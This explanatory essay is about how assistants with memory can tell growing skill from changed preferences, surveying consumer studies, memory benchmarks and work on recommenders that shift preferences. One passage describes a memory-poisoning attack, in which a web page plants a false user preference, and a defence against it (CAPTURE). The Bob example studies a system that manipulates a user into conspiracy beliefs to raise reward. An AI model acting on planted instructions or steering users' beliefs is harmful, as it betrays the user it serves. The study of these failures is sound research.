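The timing of past use gives one way to tell learning from habit. In the basic learning model, only the number of past uses matters, while a habit should depend more on recent ones. When Erdem and Keane fitted the learning model to purchase data in 1996, it did better than a standard measure of loyalty that gave recent purchases more weight. The distinction is less clear if people forget what they learned, and Ching and colleagues still list separating learning from habit as a key challenge.

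Fixed differences between people cause another problem. Imagine that half of all shoppers buy brand A 90% of the time, the other half buy it 10% of the time, and nobody learns anything. Overall, brand A gets 50% of purchases. But among people who have just bought it, 82% buy it again next time, because most of them belong to the group that always liked it. An analyst who assumed that everyone started alike would conclude that trying brand A teaches people to like it.

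Asking shoppers what they like can reveal when a model has mistaken their preferences for learning. In *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012) used survey answers and scanner records from the same consumers. They found that models without the survey answers "vastly overstated" learning about packaged goods. Adding the answers greatly reduced the evidence of learning across the group and changed the findings about how individuals learned. An earlier study with the same kind of data, *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models* (Horsky, Misra and Nelson, 2006), found that models without survey answers overestimated brand loyalty and price sensitivity. The answers improved pricing decisions even when researchers surveyed only some of the shoppers and did so infrequently.

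The shopping records don't show that people in general learn little, because most shoppers had probably tried the common brands before the records began. A beginning cook, by contrast, has most of her learning ahead of her. The correction can also remove real learning along with the false kind. Someone who says she likes brand A may like it because of what she learned from using it, and an analyst who treats her answer as a fixed taste discards that learning.

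Timing matters in Ana's case too. In January the assistant could have asked her how much she would enjoy a stew that came out well and, separately, how likely hers was to come out well. Her first answer would be evidence about V, the worth of a success, and her second would give her own estimate of p. A general question, such as whether she likes making stew, would mix the two again.

### What pharmacists buy

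People who already have the relevant knowledge can serve as a benchmark for those who lack it. In 2013 the drugstore chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 store-brand tablets with the same active ingredient and dose for $1.99. Some shoppers may find the Bayer name comforting enough to pay $4.30 more for it, and others may wrongly believe that Bayer works better, but both groups make the same purchase.

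In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) used the purchases of American households that scanned everything they bought between 2004 and 2011. They also surveyed people about their occupations and tested whether they could name the active ingredients of five headache brands. The average respondent got 59% right, and pharmacists got 89%. The researchers then compared what informed and uninformed people bought at the same store chain, in the same city and quarter of the year, allowing for income and other differences.

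The average household chose national brands for 26% of its headache remedies, and pharmacists did so for only 9%. Some of that 9% may come from other people in the household or from shops that had run out of the store brand. The figure was 5% for pharmacists who lived alone, but there were only 22 of them. People who could name all five ingredients were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than people who could name none.

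The researchers considered whether thrift could explain both people's knowledge and their purchases, since thrifty people might read labels to save money. But few people become pharmacists out of thrift, and working in health care did not predict buying store-brand salt or sugar. They also considered that pharmacists might get free samples at work, but occupation still made a sizable difference among people who were no longer employed.

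Bronnenberg and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in knowledge by assuming that informed and uninformed shoppers would get the same real benefit from each product. This is plausible for aspirin, although a person who believes in Bayer may get more relief from it. They excluded products that differ in features such as flavor, where people can reasonably want different things.

Most of Ana's choices are of the kind they excluded. Chefs bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average consumer. If Ana switched to cheaper salt, better information would therefore be a good explanation. But across all 241 kinds of food and drink in the study, including those staples, being a chef reduced the chance of buying the national brand by only 2% on average. Skilled cooks' choices don't provide a similar standard for choosing between stew and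 stir-fry. Skilled cooks may make more slow dishes, but people who like slow cooking are also more likely to become skilled at it. Treating experienced reviewers' choices as the standard for beer would make Mia's lagers a mistake, because those reviewers prefer strong ales.

The comparison is also between different people, and no shopper in it went from knowing nothing to knowing what a pharmacist knows. An assistant could run a stronger test by telling Ana a relevant fact, without a recommendation, and seeing whether she changes her choice.

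### Quick and slow decisions

How long a person takes to choose is also evidence, and an app can easily record it. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the fact that the option a person chooses more often isn't always the one they value more on average. Suppose Ana slightly prefers stir-fry on six evenings out of ten and strongly prefers stew on the other four. She picks stir-fry 60% of the time, although she values stew more on average. The percentages alone can't rule this out, so analysts usually do so by assuming that her moods vary symmetrically around her average preference.

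Response times can sometimes remove the need to assume how a person's moods vary, because people decide faster when the difference between two options is large. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if a person chooses one option more often than the other among choices made within one second, within two seconds, and within every other time limit, then the person values that option at least as much on average, whatever the pattern of their moods.

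In a hypothetical example, Ana chooses stir-fry on 60 of 100 evenings and stew on the other 40. If she chose stir-fry 40 times and stew 10 times within five seconds, and stir-fry also led at every other time limit, she prefers stir-fry. If she instead chose stir-fry 10 times and stew 30 times within five seconds, the rule can't determine her preference, because stew leads among the fast choices and stir-fry leads overall. An analyst who only counted her choices would have concluded that she prefers stir-fry, and might have been wrong.

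Decision times can also reveal Ana's preference between dishes she has never had to choose between. Suppose she picks a quick pasta over stew 80% of the time, and over liver 80% of the time too. If her moods vary symmetrically, the relevant measure for each pair is the time within which she makes the fastest quarter (20% divided by 80%) of her pasta choices, not the average time, which could give the wrong answer. If this is six seconds against stew and two seconds against liver, she rejects liver more easily, so she prefers stew to liver.

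Decision times are more useful for a long record, because they can separate a stronger preference from more careful choosing. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, a person gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in worth, and a careful person sets a higher threshold. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the choice probabilities depend only on the product of the difference in worth and the threshold. Doubling either one would raise Ana's share of slow dishes from 80% to 94%. But doubling her threshold would make her decisions take about three times as long on average, while doubling the difference in worth would make them take about a quarter less time. The models of mouse behavior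 in which steadier choices were mistaken for stronger wants did not include decision times.

However, response times alone do not separate skill from value. Attempting a stew is worth the same to Ana on both readings, so she would decide equally fast. Response times help identify skill only when combined with other evidence, such as her response to the offer of a ready-made stew. If she refused that offer instantly in January, it would be stronger evidence that she was indifferent to stew than if she hesitated first.

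*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that response times improved predictions in an experiment on choices between payments now and later. Echenique and colleagues tried to estimate the average preference of many anonymous people. They found that a method using only choices stayed biased however much data it had, and that adding response times removed the bias. They assumed that everyone shares one threshold, and they note that the usual data sets for training language models on people's preferences don't yet include response times.

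To compare January with August, an assistant would have to assume that Ana's threshold stayed the same, which is doubtful for someone who is learning. She also gets faster at reading recipes and finding the right button, and this would look like a growing preference for whatever she picks. On any given evening, a slow answer may mean that she likes the two dishes almost equally, or that something interrupted her.

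### When the yardstick moves

An assistant could instead ask Ana the same questions every few months, such as how good her cooking is from 1 to 10. Suppose she answers 6 in January and 6 in August. She may not have improved, or she may have improved a great deal and become harder to please. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organizations, introduced names for such possibilities in 1976:

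- Alpha change is a real change on a fixed yardstick. Ana goes from 4 to 7 and means the same by each number as before.
- Beta change is a change in the numbers on the yardstick. After months of better food, Ana gives a 6 to a stew that she would have given a 9 in January.
- Gamma change is a change in what the question means to her. In January, cooking well meant having dinner ready by seven, and in August it means depth of flavor.

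Educational researchers ran into the problem independently. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, a historical review, describes a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the program than before it, but said in interviews that it had been good for them. In 1979, Howard and colleagues suggested that the ratings and interviews conflicted because participants now judged dogmatism by a different standard. They called this change a response shift.

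Medical researchers adopted the term because patients often adapt to serious illness. In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) define response shift as a change in a person's internal standards, values, or understanding of quality of life. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a later review, calls these changes recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization. A patient who can no longer run may come to care more about friends and report the same quality of life as before.

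When a patient's priorities change, a researcher has more trouble comparing scores to tell whether a treatment worked, but Ana's assistant is trying to detect such changes. It should therefore correct only for the part of response shift that comes from changes in how she uses the rating scale, and keep the part that comes from changes in what she cares about. To do this, it needs to ask her what matters to her as well as how well things are going.

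Howard and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the then-test. Right after people rate themselves at the end of a program, they rate how they were at the start, so that both ratings use the same standard. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he says the 8 should have been a 6. He improved by 3 points according to his original ratings, but by only 1 point according to his present standard. The other 2 points are the response shift.

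The then-test depends on memory, and Ana may not remember her January stews well. She may also assume that eight months of practice must have improved her cooking, and so rate her January self lower. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* calls such a belief an implicit theory of change. Ana's apparent gain of 4 points could partly reflect that belief. The paper also warns that when researchers study one person instead of a group, a change in how that person ranks the parts of life may reflect only mood or measurement error.

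An assistant has options here that most clinics lack. If it kept Ana's January notes or a photograph of the dish, she could rate those again instead of rating the dish from memory. It could also ask her to score the same written description each time, such as a stew with tender meat and a watery sauce. If she gave it an 8 for skill in January and a 5 in August, her standards have risen. The description would work less well for measuring enjoyment, since a lower score might also mean she no longer likes thin sauces.

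Interviews can show why an answer changed, but they don't settle the matter either. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of research on patients' own accounts, covers 14 studies. In all 14, researchers inferred that response shift had occurred, but they had also set out to examine it, and in 10 they noted possible alternative explanations. Patients' new priorities and new definitions of health also tended to appear together, so even a careful interviewer may have trouble telling which came first.

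### No help today, but ask again tomorrow

HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on distracting websites, shows how relying on a single question can go wrong. Users choose which sites they want to visit less and how much HabitLab should interfere. An easy intervention might show a timer, while a hard one might close the page when time runs out. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, studied how these choices changed.

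Most users wanted some intervention when they installed HabitLab. The 1,240 people who answered the question about difficulty at least 200 times chose easier and easier settings, and by the 200th answer, 73% chose no intervention. An assistant with only this record might reasonably conclude that these users no longer cared about wasting time online.

In another study, with 644 users, HabitLab also asked when it should ask again, offering the next visit, an hour, a day or a week. The next visit was the favorite of 44% of users, more than any other option. The most common combination of answers was no intervention now and another question on the next visit. People who had lost interest should have chosen to wait a week. But users who settled into refusing help seldom went back to harder interventions.

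Kovacs and colleagues suggest that users gave in to temptation while reassuring themselves that they would soon get back on track. If so, their values stayed the same but their self-control failed. The researchers also mention that priorities may have changed, for instance after a deadline passed, or that the interventions may have stopped working. Some users may have wanted the question itself as a reminder, although visits were no shorter when it appeared. A user may also no longer need help because they have broken the habit, which would be growing competence. How much time that person spends on the site without an intervention would be good evidence for or against this.

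The 1,240 users are a selected group, since people who uninstalled HabitLab early aren't among them. Some of those people may have left because they had reached their goal, and others because they had given it up.

Assuming that users would repeat their last choice was about 93% accurate, even when they were asked at most once a week. That accuracy is enough to choose a setting they will accept today, but it doesn't show whether they would be glad of it, so better prediction would not resolve the conflict between the two answers. Kovacs and colleagues propose asking people in advance how difficult they want future interventions to be. Someone who commits to hard interventions for next week probably still has the goal. Declining both today's help and next week's is better evidence that the goal has changed.

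Ana's assistant could likewise ask what she wants tonight, what she hopes to cook in a few months, and whether her last stew came out as she intended. If she asks for quick dishes every night but still hopes to master stew, her nightly choices alone would misrepresent what she values. She might keep naming stew as a goal after she has stopped meaning it, so the assistant also needs to check her stated hopes against what she does when a stew is easy to make.

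### The evidence compared

| Evidence | What it can separate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Results of each attempt | High skill from low skill, and so a competent cook from a keen beginner | Few early attempts; help from the assistant; changing standards of success |
| A ready-made version of the difficult option | Lack of skill from lack of interest | Comes too late once the person has changed; also removes the effort and the pleasure of doing it |
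| Stated preferences joined to choices | Lasting differences between people from learning | Stated preferences may themselves result from learning |
| Informed people as a benchmark | Mistaken beliefs from real preferences | Assumes that everyone wants the same thing, so it suits aspirin better than dinner |
| Response times | A strong preference from careful or noisy choosing | Cannot split skill from value; practice and interruptions change the times |
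| Repeated ratings, with a new rating of the past | A real change from a change in standards | Faulty memory, and beliefs about how much one ought to have changed |
| Separate questions about now and later | A lapse from an abandoned goal | People may misjudge or flatter their future selves |

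## What assistants with memory do when a preference changes

An assistant can use such evidence only if it has kept it. What it can work out about Ana therefore depends on what it stores about her and what it does when a new entry contradicts an old one.

### Records, summaries and files

Some assistants keep the raw records and search them when a request comes in. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that splits a user's history into short pieces and retrieves up to eight that are closest in meaning to the request. If Ana asks for a stew recipe, the search will probably return her earlier stews and miss the many evenings when she chose something else. If she asks what to cook tonight, her quick dinners from January and her slow ones from August may match equally well, because the search ignores dates.

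Other assistants have a language model write a summary of the user and rewrite it as new records arrive. In *VitaBench 2.0*, the model is told to keep what is still valid, update what the new records contradict and add what is new, within about 4,096 tokens. By August, Ana's summary might read "has moved from quick dinners to slow cooking". That describes her choices correctly, but if both her January stews failed, the model may well have dropped that detail months earlier as unimportant, even though it is the best evidence that she has since learned to cook.

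An assistant can also keep a file and read all of it before answering. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a file that a language model fills by condensing the oldest parts of the conversation. Such a file is another summary. Its advantage over a searchable store is that the assistant sees every line, whatever Ana asks.

All these designs need a way to handle contradictions. Four common rules would treat Ana's record differently:

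| Rule | Ana's record in August | When it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | "Prefers slow dishes" replaces "prefers quick dishes" | Her taste or values changed for good | If only her skill grew, the old note was wrong from the start, and the assistant now believes in a change of taste that never happened |
| Fade | Quick dishes count for less the longer she goes without choosing them | She has gradually lost interest in them | When she is busy again in September, the assistant has forgotten what she cooks on busy days |
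| Keep dated versions | Quick dishes until May, slow dishes since | The assistant may have to reinterpret the past | The dates show when her choices changed but not why |
| Attach a context | Slow dishes on free evenings, quick ones on workdays | Her circumstances changed | If she learned to cook during the holidays, the assistant keeps suggesting beginner's dishes on workdays |

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) combines several of these rules in one system. It sorts entries into stable values, context-specific preferences and passing goals, and each kind fades at its own rate. Before a learned adjustment is applied, a stable value keeps 74% of its strength after 30 days without confirmation, a context-specific preference keeps 5%, and a passing goal keeps almost none.

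None of these rates suits a note about what Ana can't do yet. "Stews tend to fail" should lose weight as she practices, however little time that takes, and keep its weight if she goes six months without cooking.

### Finding the right entry

*VitaBench 2.0* has 56 fictional users and 819 tasks, such as ordering a meal or booking a hotel. The assistant must infer what each user likes from years of simulated conversations and purchases, about 20% of which are misleading or irrelevant. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50% of the tasks when it could read the whole history, 45% with a rewritten summary and 43% with retrieved records. Memory was only part of the difficulty, since DeepSeek's models averaged just 53% even when the researchers gave them the user's true preferences.

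One of the fictional users is a 26-year-old whose diet changes over a year. She gives up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes in March, comes to love durian in the summer, and later stops eating pork. In September she asks for a Cantonese sweet soup at room temperature. She doesn't mention that she wants durian in it, or that she orders only from shops rated at least 4.3.

Given either the summary or the full history, the assistant ordered durian soup from a shop rated 5.0. Given retrieved records, it accounted for the durian but not the minimum rating, and ordered the same soup from a shop rated 4.0. The search also ranked an old order of spicy Sichuan food as the best match for her dessert craving. Across her 20 tasks, the summary scored 0.18 higher than retrieval on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues chose her to illustrate the difference, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

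Li and colleagues found a similar problem with preferences about how the assistant helps, such as how much it explains and when it asks before acting. Their test, MemPABench, has four simulated users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Each goes through 99 sessions over a simulated four months. Each user changes one preference on five occasions, each time because of the consequences of something the assistant did. For example, a user might want to approve future messages after the assistant sends one too early.

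Without memory, the assistants chose the right way of helping 49.6% of the time, not much better than the 45.2% expected from random choice. They did no better with three systems that search stored records, at about 50%, but reached 59.2% with the file. Before choosing, the assistants had a relevant preference in front of them in 7 of the 334 cases examined with the search systems and in 60 of the 111 examined with the file. In two cases that the researchers traced in detail, every system had stored the preference, but the searches did not return it.

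The file also helped assistants handle changed preferences. With it, they were right both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory. But it made them worse at handling users who wanted different things at work and in private life. They got both settings right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. One user had asked in a private conversation to deal with one task at a time, and most of the assistants then applied this at work too.

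In *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models also used stored entries where they didn't belong. The paper used 2,500 real conversations with chatbots to test, among other things, whether a model could tell facts about the user from role-play. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 26% of cases on its own, and in at most 22% with any of seven memory systems. If Ana once planned a banquet for a character in a story, such an assistant might later suggest the same dishes for her own dinner.

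Models did better at updating a stored profile, a task in which they received the profile and a new conversation and had to return a corrected version. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human-checked answer, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.78. Two human annotators scored 0.84 against each other, so the models have less room for improvement than the score suggests. However, GPT-5.2 also wrote the new conversations, which may have given it an advantage.

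### Noticing a change and deciding whether to believe it

People often mention an event without saying how it changed what they want. In *HorizonBench*, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct answers, but never mentions the new preference. The assistant must choose from five replies the one that suits her now, and one of the other four matches her old preference.

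The best of the 25 models in the main comparison answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday performance. In a smaller but more informative experiment with newer models, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% when it received only the relevant conversations, no better than with the full history. Its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points when one added sentence stated the change, so the model had failed to infer the change even with all the relevant evidence.

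That conclusion isn't always safe. To make the simulated changes realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them, before and after a planned new experience, to rate preferences it might affect. In 17.5% of cases, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most experiences didn't produce a change of this kind. Some of the movement may also be noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice.

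*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) looked for changes in about a million real records of what users engaged with. In 77% of the patterns it found, the user kept returning to the same kind of content, and in 13% the interest faded. The paper recommends giving less weight to a preference that has faded, which is reasonable for suggestions whatever the cause. But someone who stops watching videos about chopping onions may have learned to chop them, in which case an assistant would be wrong to record that they lost interest in cooking.

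Even a change that a user states openly may need checking. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether models respond to evidence or merely to conversational pressure. It uses 2,400 written or generated histories about health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions new evidence changes the user's view, while in others the conversation pushes toward a different view without evidence. One score is the share of evidence sessions in which the model revised its estimate of the user's view, minus the share of pressure sessions in which it did so. A perfect score is 1. With earlier sessions available, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42, though both models are old by late-2026 standards.

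Myakala and colleagues conclude that models that adapt well to real changes are bad at resisting drift. That conclusion depends on a separate drift score, which is hard to trust because the published formula gives a model full marks whenever the user's true view stays the same, whatever the model does. The models also only read transcripts and estimated the user's views, so the test can't show that the models would have changed anyone's mind.

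Hossain and colleagues deal with a cruder kind of false change, in which someone plants a preference in the assistant's memory. A recipe page that Ana asks her assistant to read might contain the sentence "the user now buys only this brand of stock". *CAPTURE* can accept such an entry, limit it to a context, hold it back until something confirms it, or ask Ana. The researchers compared it with simpler rules on 480 simulated histories:

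| Rule | Real updates followed | Planted preferences that affected a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the most recent record | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Replace old entries but keep their history | 81.5% | 34.8% |
| Trust only what arrives through the user | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| *CAPTURE* | 83.5% | 11.5% |

*CAPTURE* was also much better at recognizing when a preference applied only in one context. When a user wanted different things in two contexts, it attached the context to the preference in 71% of cases, while the system that replaced old entries did so in 4%. But attackers who could study the released model raised their success rate against it from 11.5% to 24.7%, slightly above their rate against the rule of trusting only the user.

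The researchers then recruited 40 people, who each used an assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, participants labeled every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. The researchers replayed these histories to each system and planted six false preferences per person. These affected replies in 12% of cases with *CAPTURE* and 28% with the system that replaced old entries. *CAPTURE*'s replies beat those of an assistant without personalization in 67.5% of comparisons, against 63.0% for the other system, which is a small difference in a study of 40 people. When *CAPTURE* asked a question, it received the participant's own label as the answer, and live users would answer less reliably.

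### The kinds of change in the tests

| Test | Changes it contains | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| *VitaBench 2.0* | Preferences that appear, disappear or shift, in food, shopping, travel and leisure | An order or booking that fits the current preferences |
| *AlpsBench* | New or corrected information about the user | A correct profile, and replies that use it well |
| *HorizonBench* | Several related preferences that change after a life event | The reply that fits the current preference |
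| *BeliefShift* | Views that stay stable, follow evidence, contradict earlier views or come under pressure | A correct estimate of the user's view, or spotting a contradiction |
| MemPABench | Preferences about help that change after something the assistant did | The way of helping that the user now wants |
| *CAPTURE* | Sudden, gradual, recurring and context-dependent changes, plus planted ones | Following real changes and ignoring planted ones |

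None of these scores depends on recognizing that a user has become more skilled. A conversation in *AlpsBench* could well include a user who mentions passing a French exam, and a model could earn credit for storing that fact. But the model wouldn't have to work out whether the user now asks for French novels because they can read them or because they have come to care about French literature. Similarly, if one of the 40 participants had come to want shorter explanations, they would probably have labeled that preference genuine whether they had learned more or just lost patience with long ones.

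An assistant could therefore get full marks on every test in the table and still mistake Ana's new skill for a new taste. To catch that error, a test would need pairs of users who make the same choices for different reasons, and would have to score whether the assistant keeps or drops advice meant for beginners.

### When the profile shapes the choices

Hossain and colleagues had all 40 participants use the same neutral assistant, which stored no preferences, so that none of the systems being compared would influence the histories. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the feedback that occurs in ordinary use, where the assistant's picture of a person affects the choices it learns from.

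Suppose Ana likes quick and slow dishes equally. On half of evenings she takes whatever the assistant suggests first, and on the other half she picks at random. If her profile contains "prefers quick dishes", the assistant puts quick dishes first and she picks them 75% of the time. If it contains "prefers slow dishes", she picks slow ones 75% of the time. Either profile looks correct, though Ana has no preference. The assistant could find this out by shuffling its suggestions on some evenings.

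The loop can also change Ana herself. In January, on the skill reading, she would love a good stew but usually fails at it, so she picks slow dishes only 7% of the time when the order of suggestions doesn't sway her. If she again takes the first suggestion on half of all evenings, she will cook about one stew a month with an assistant that lists quick dishes first, and about 16 with one that lists slow dishes first. With that much practice, her chance of success might rise from 0.3 to 0.8, and she would then choose slow dishes 80% of the time even without the push. The first assistant would record that she likes quick food and the second that she likes stew, even though she wants the same things from dinner in both cases.

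To measure such influence, one has to estimate what would have happened without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed doing this before a company releases a new recommender:

1. Train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it learns how their preferences tend to develop.
2. Use the model to predict how preferences would develop under the new recommender.
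3. Predict how they would develop under a baseline that seems safe, such as the way people would change if the system didn't interfere.
4. Compare the two predictions.

If the model predicted that a stew's value to Ana would rise from 2.4 to 6.4 with the new suggestions, but only to 4.4 without them, the suggestions would account for half of the rise.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The model estimated those preferences well and predicted how they would respond to recommenders it had no usage data for. Recommenders trained to maximize long-term engagement had an incentive to move users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Penalizing recommenders for moving preferences too far from the baseline avoided this while still producing engagement, though that result doesn't settle whether this is the right objective.

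The results depend on simulated users who change in ways the model can learn. Nobody observes the baseline for a real person. The method also treats changes in choices as changes in preferences. If the suggestions taught Ana to cook, a stew would be worth more to her because she could now make it, and the method would count this as a shift in her preferences. Penalizing that shift would discourage the assistant from teaching her.

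Newer work captures only part of the feedback loop between assistants and users. The 2024 mathematical analysis of recommenders that treat preferences as fixed describes the mechanism but includes no data from real users. In MemPABench, each assistant builds up its own history because the simulated users react to what it does. But those users' preferences change only at five scripted events, so an assistant can't gradually change them. To estimate how much a real assistant changes people, a company would probably have to randomly vary the assistant's suggestions and follow the same users for months.

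### When help changes what a person can do

Researchers have randomly assigned help and found that it affects skill. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students practicing mathematics. Some used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a version that gave hints designed to protect learning, and a control group used neither. The students then took an exam without AI.

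| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with the control group | Exam grades without AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with hints | 127% higher | About the same |

An assistant that judged these students by their practice would have concluded that both groups were doing very well. Asking the students wouldn't have helped much either, because those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

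Adults can also learn less when they use an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than people who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may already have been keener to learn.

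Help can also improve how people later perform without it, as in the five-month school trial of adaptive practice. The effect depends on which part of the work the assistant leaves to the person.

In both experiments with negative results, people failed to gain a skill. There is weaker evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

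Suppose Nadia, the programmer, loses skill in this way. A working program she wrote herself is worth 10 to her, and one the assistant wrote is worth 6. At first she succeeds on her own eight times in ten, so writing the code herself is worth 8 on average. With β at 1, she chooses to write it herself 88% of the time. After a year of leaving the harder parts to the assistant, she succeeds only four times in ten, so writing the code herself is now worth 4 on average, and she chooses it 12% of the time.

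A programmer's record shows that she used to like writing code and now likes to delegate. The record would look the same whether she had lost some of her skill or had kept it and come to care half as much about writing the code herself. If the assistant stores "prefers to delegate" and starts taking over whole tasks without asking, she gets even less practice, which makes the note more accurate over time.

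Having her occasionally do a task without help would show whether she can still do the work, provided she agrees to it and failing would do little harm. The assistant could also ask whether she would write more of the code herself if she were as good at it as she was last year. If she would, she still wants what she wanted then, and "prefers to delegate" is the wrong note to keep.

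## Freezing or overriding a real change of values

If Nadia still wants to write her own code, an assistant that stores "prefers to delegate" discards a settled value because her skill changed. The same error can happen when skill grows. Suppose Ana asked in January for dinners that are ready by seven so that she can eat with her daughter. By August she cooks well, and the assistant drops that request along with the shortcuts and warnings she needed as a beginner. It starts suggesting dishes that aren't ready until nine, so her daughter eats without her.

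An assistant can also keep acting on a value the person has given up, which is one form of lock-in. For example, Ana gives up meat because she now thinks buying it is wrong, and she mentions this once. The assistant that orders her groceries has hundreds of older entries about beef and chicken, so it keeps spending her money on meat.

The assistant may also notice a new value and treat it as a mistake to correct. Suppose Leo decides he would rather teach beginners than perform. The assistant attributes this to nerves, keeps adding auditions to his calendar, and never reminds him to apply for a teaching course, so he misses the deadline.

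Better evidence about what changed would prevent many of these errors, but even an assistant that knew exactly how Leo's values had changed would need a reason to serve his new values rather than his old ones.

### Bob and Derek

Carroll and colleagues built their model of changing preferences to study this question. At each step the system acts, and its action can change the person as well as the situation. Each version of the person has a reward function, which also applies to what the system does while the person is in another state. For example, a sober person can object to having a tenth drink later, however much they will want it by then.

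Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the system stops, Bob returns to his original views. The two versions of Bob rate the system's actions like this:

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system optimizes for whatever Bob wants at each moment, as recommender systems trained on clicks roughly do. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still has his original views. Each later exposure scores +100, because by then he is a believer. Over two steps, exposing him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, exposing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. So a system that plans three or more steps ahead will change Bob, even though he objects at the start.

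A system that serves only Bob's initial wants will leave him alone if he starts with his original views. But if he is already a believer when the system learns what he wants, it will show him conspiracy content indefinitely. If he returned to his original views, it would turn him back into a believer. Relearning his wants from time to time might not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask to stay one.

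Serving a person's initial wants can also push the person away from those wants. Carroll and colleagues show this with Derek, a character adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he doesn't pursue it on his own. A system that serves this ambition prompts him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step at −10. The system keeps prompting him because it still uses the ratings he gave before he tried it.

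Carroll and colleagues argue that adding up the scores to show that Bob is better off as a believer assumes that both versions of him use the same scale. Each version could also exaggerate to get its way. If the original Bob rated exposure at −1,000 to protect himself, the believer could rate it at +1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop there.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer could give such a system. The table shows how each would affect Bob if he starts with his original views and Derek if he starts out ambitious.

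| Objective | Whose wants count | Bob | Derek | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Shows him the content | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows him the content | Urges him on until the last step | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Urges him on | Lock-in, and sometimes misery |
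| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Urges him on | Can still cause unwanted influence, and gives up on improving wants |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their wants develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The present person, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Urges him on | Can still cause unwanted influence, and limits what the system can do |
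| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

Six of the eight systems are too permissive in at least one case. The final-reward system urges Derek to write until the last step and then lets him stop, because once he stops, he admires poets again and will rate all those years highly. The natural-shifts system also urges him to write, because left to himself he would never have tried being a poet and would still want to be one. The myopic system doesn't plan far enough ahead to benefit from changing Bob, but short planning creates other problems. For example, it gives the system an incentive to use misleading headlines, which get clicks now but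 lose readers' trust later.

The other two objectives are too cautious. The constrained objective forbids any change in the person's wants that would not have happened anyway. ParetoUD allows influence, but only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. When two versions of a person disagree as sharply as the two Bobs do, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

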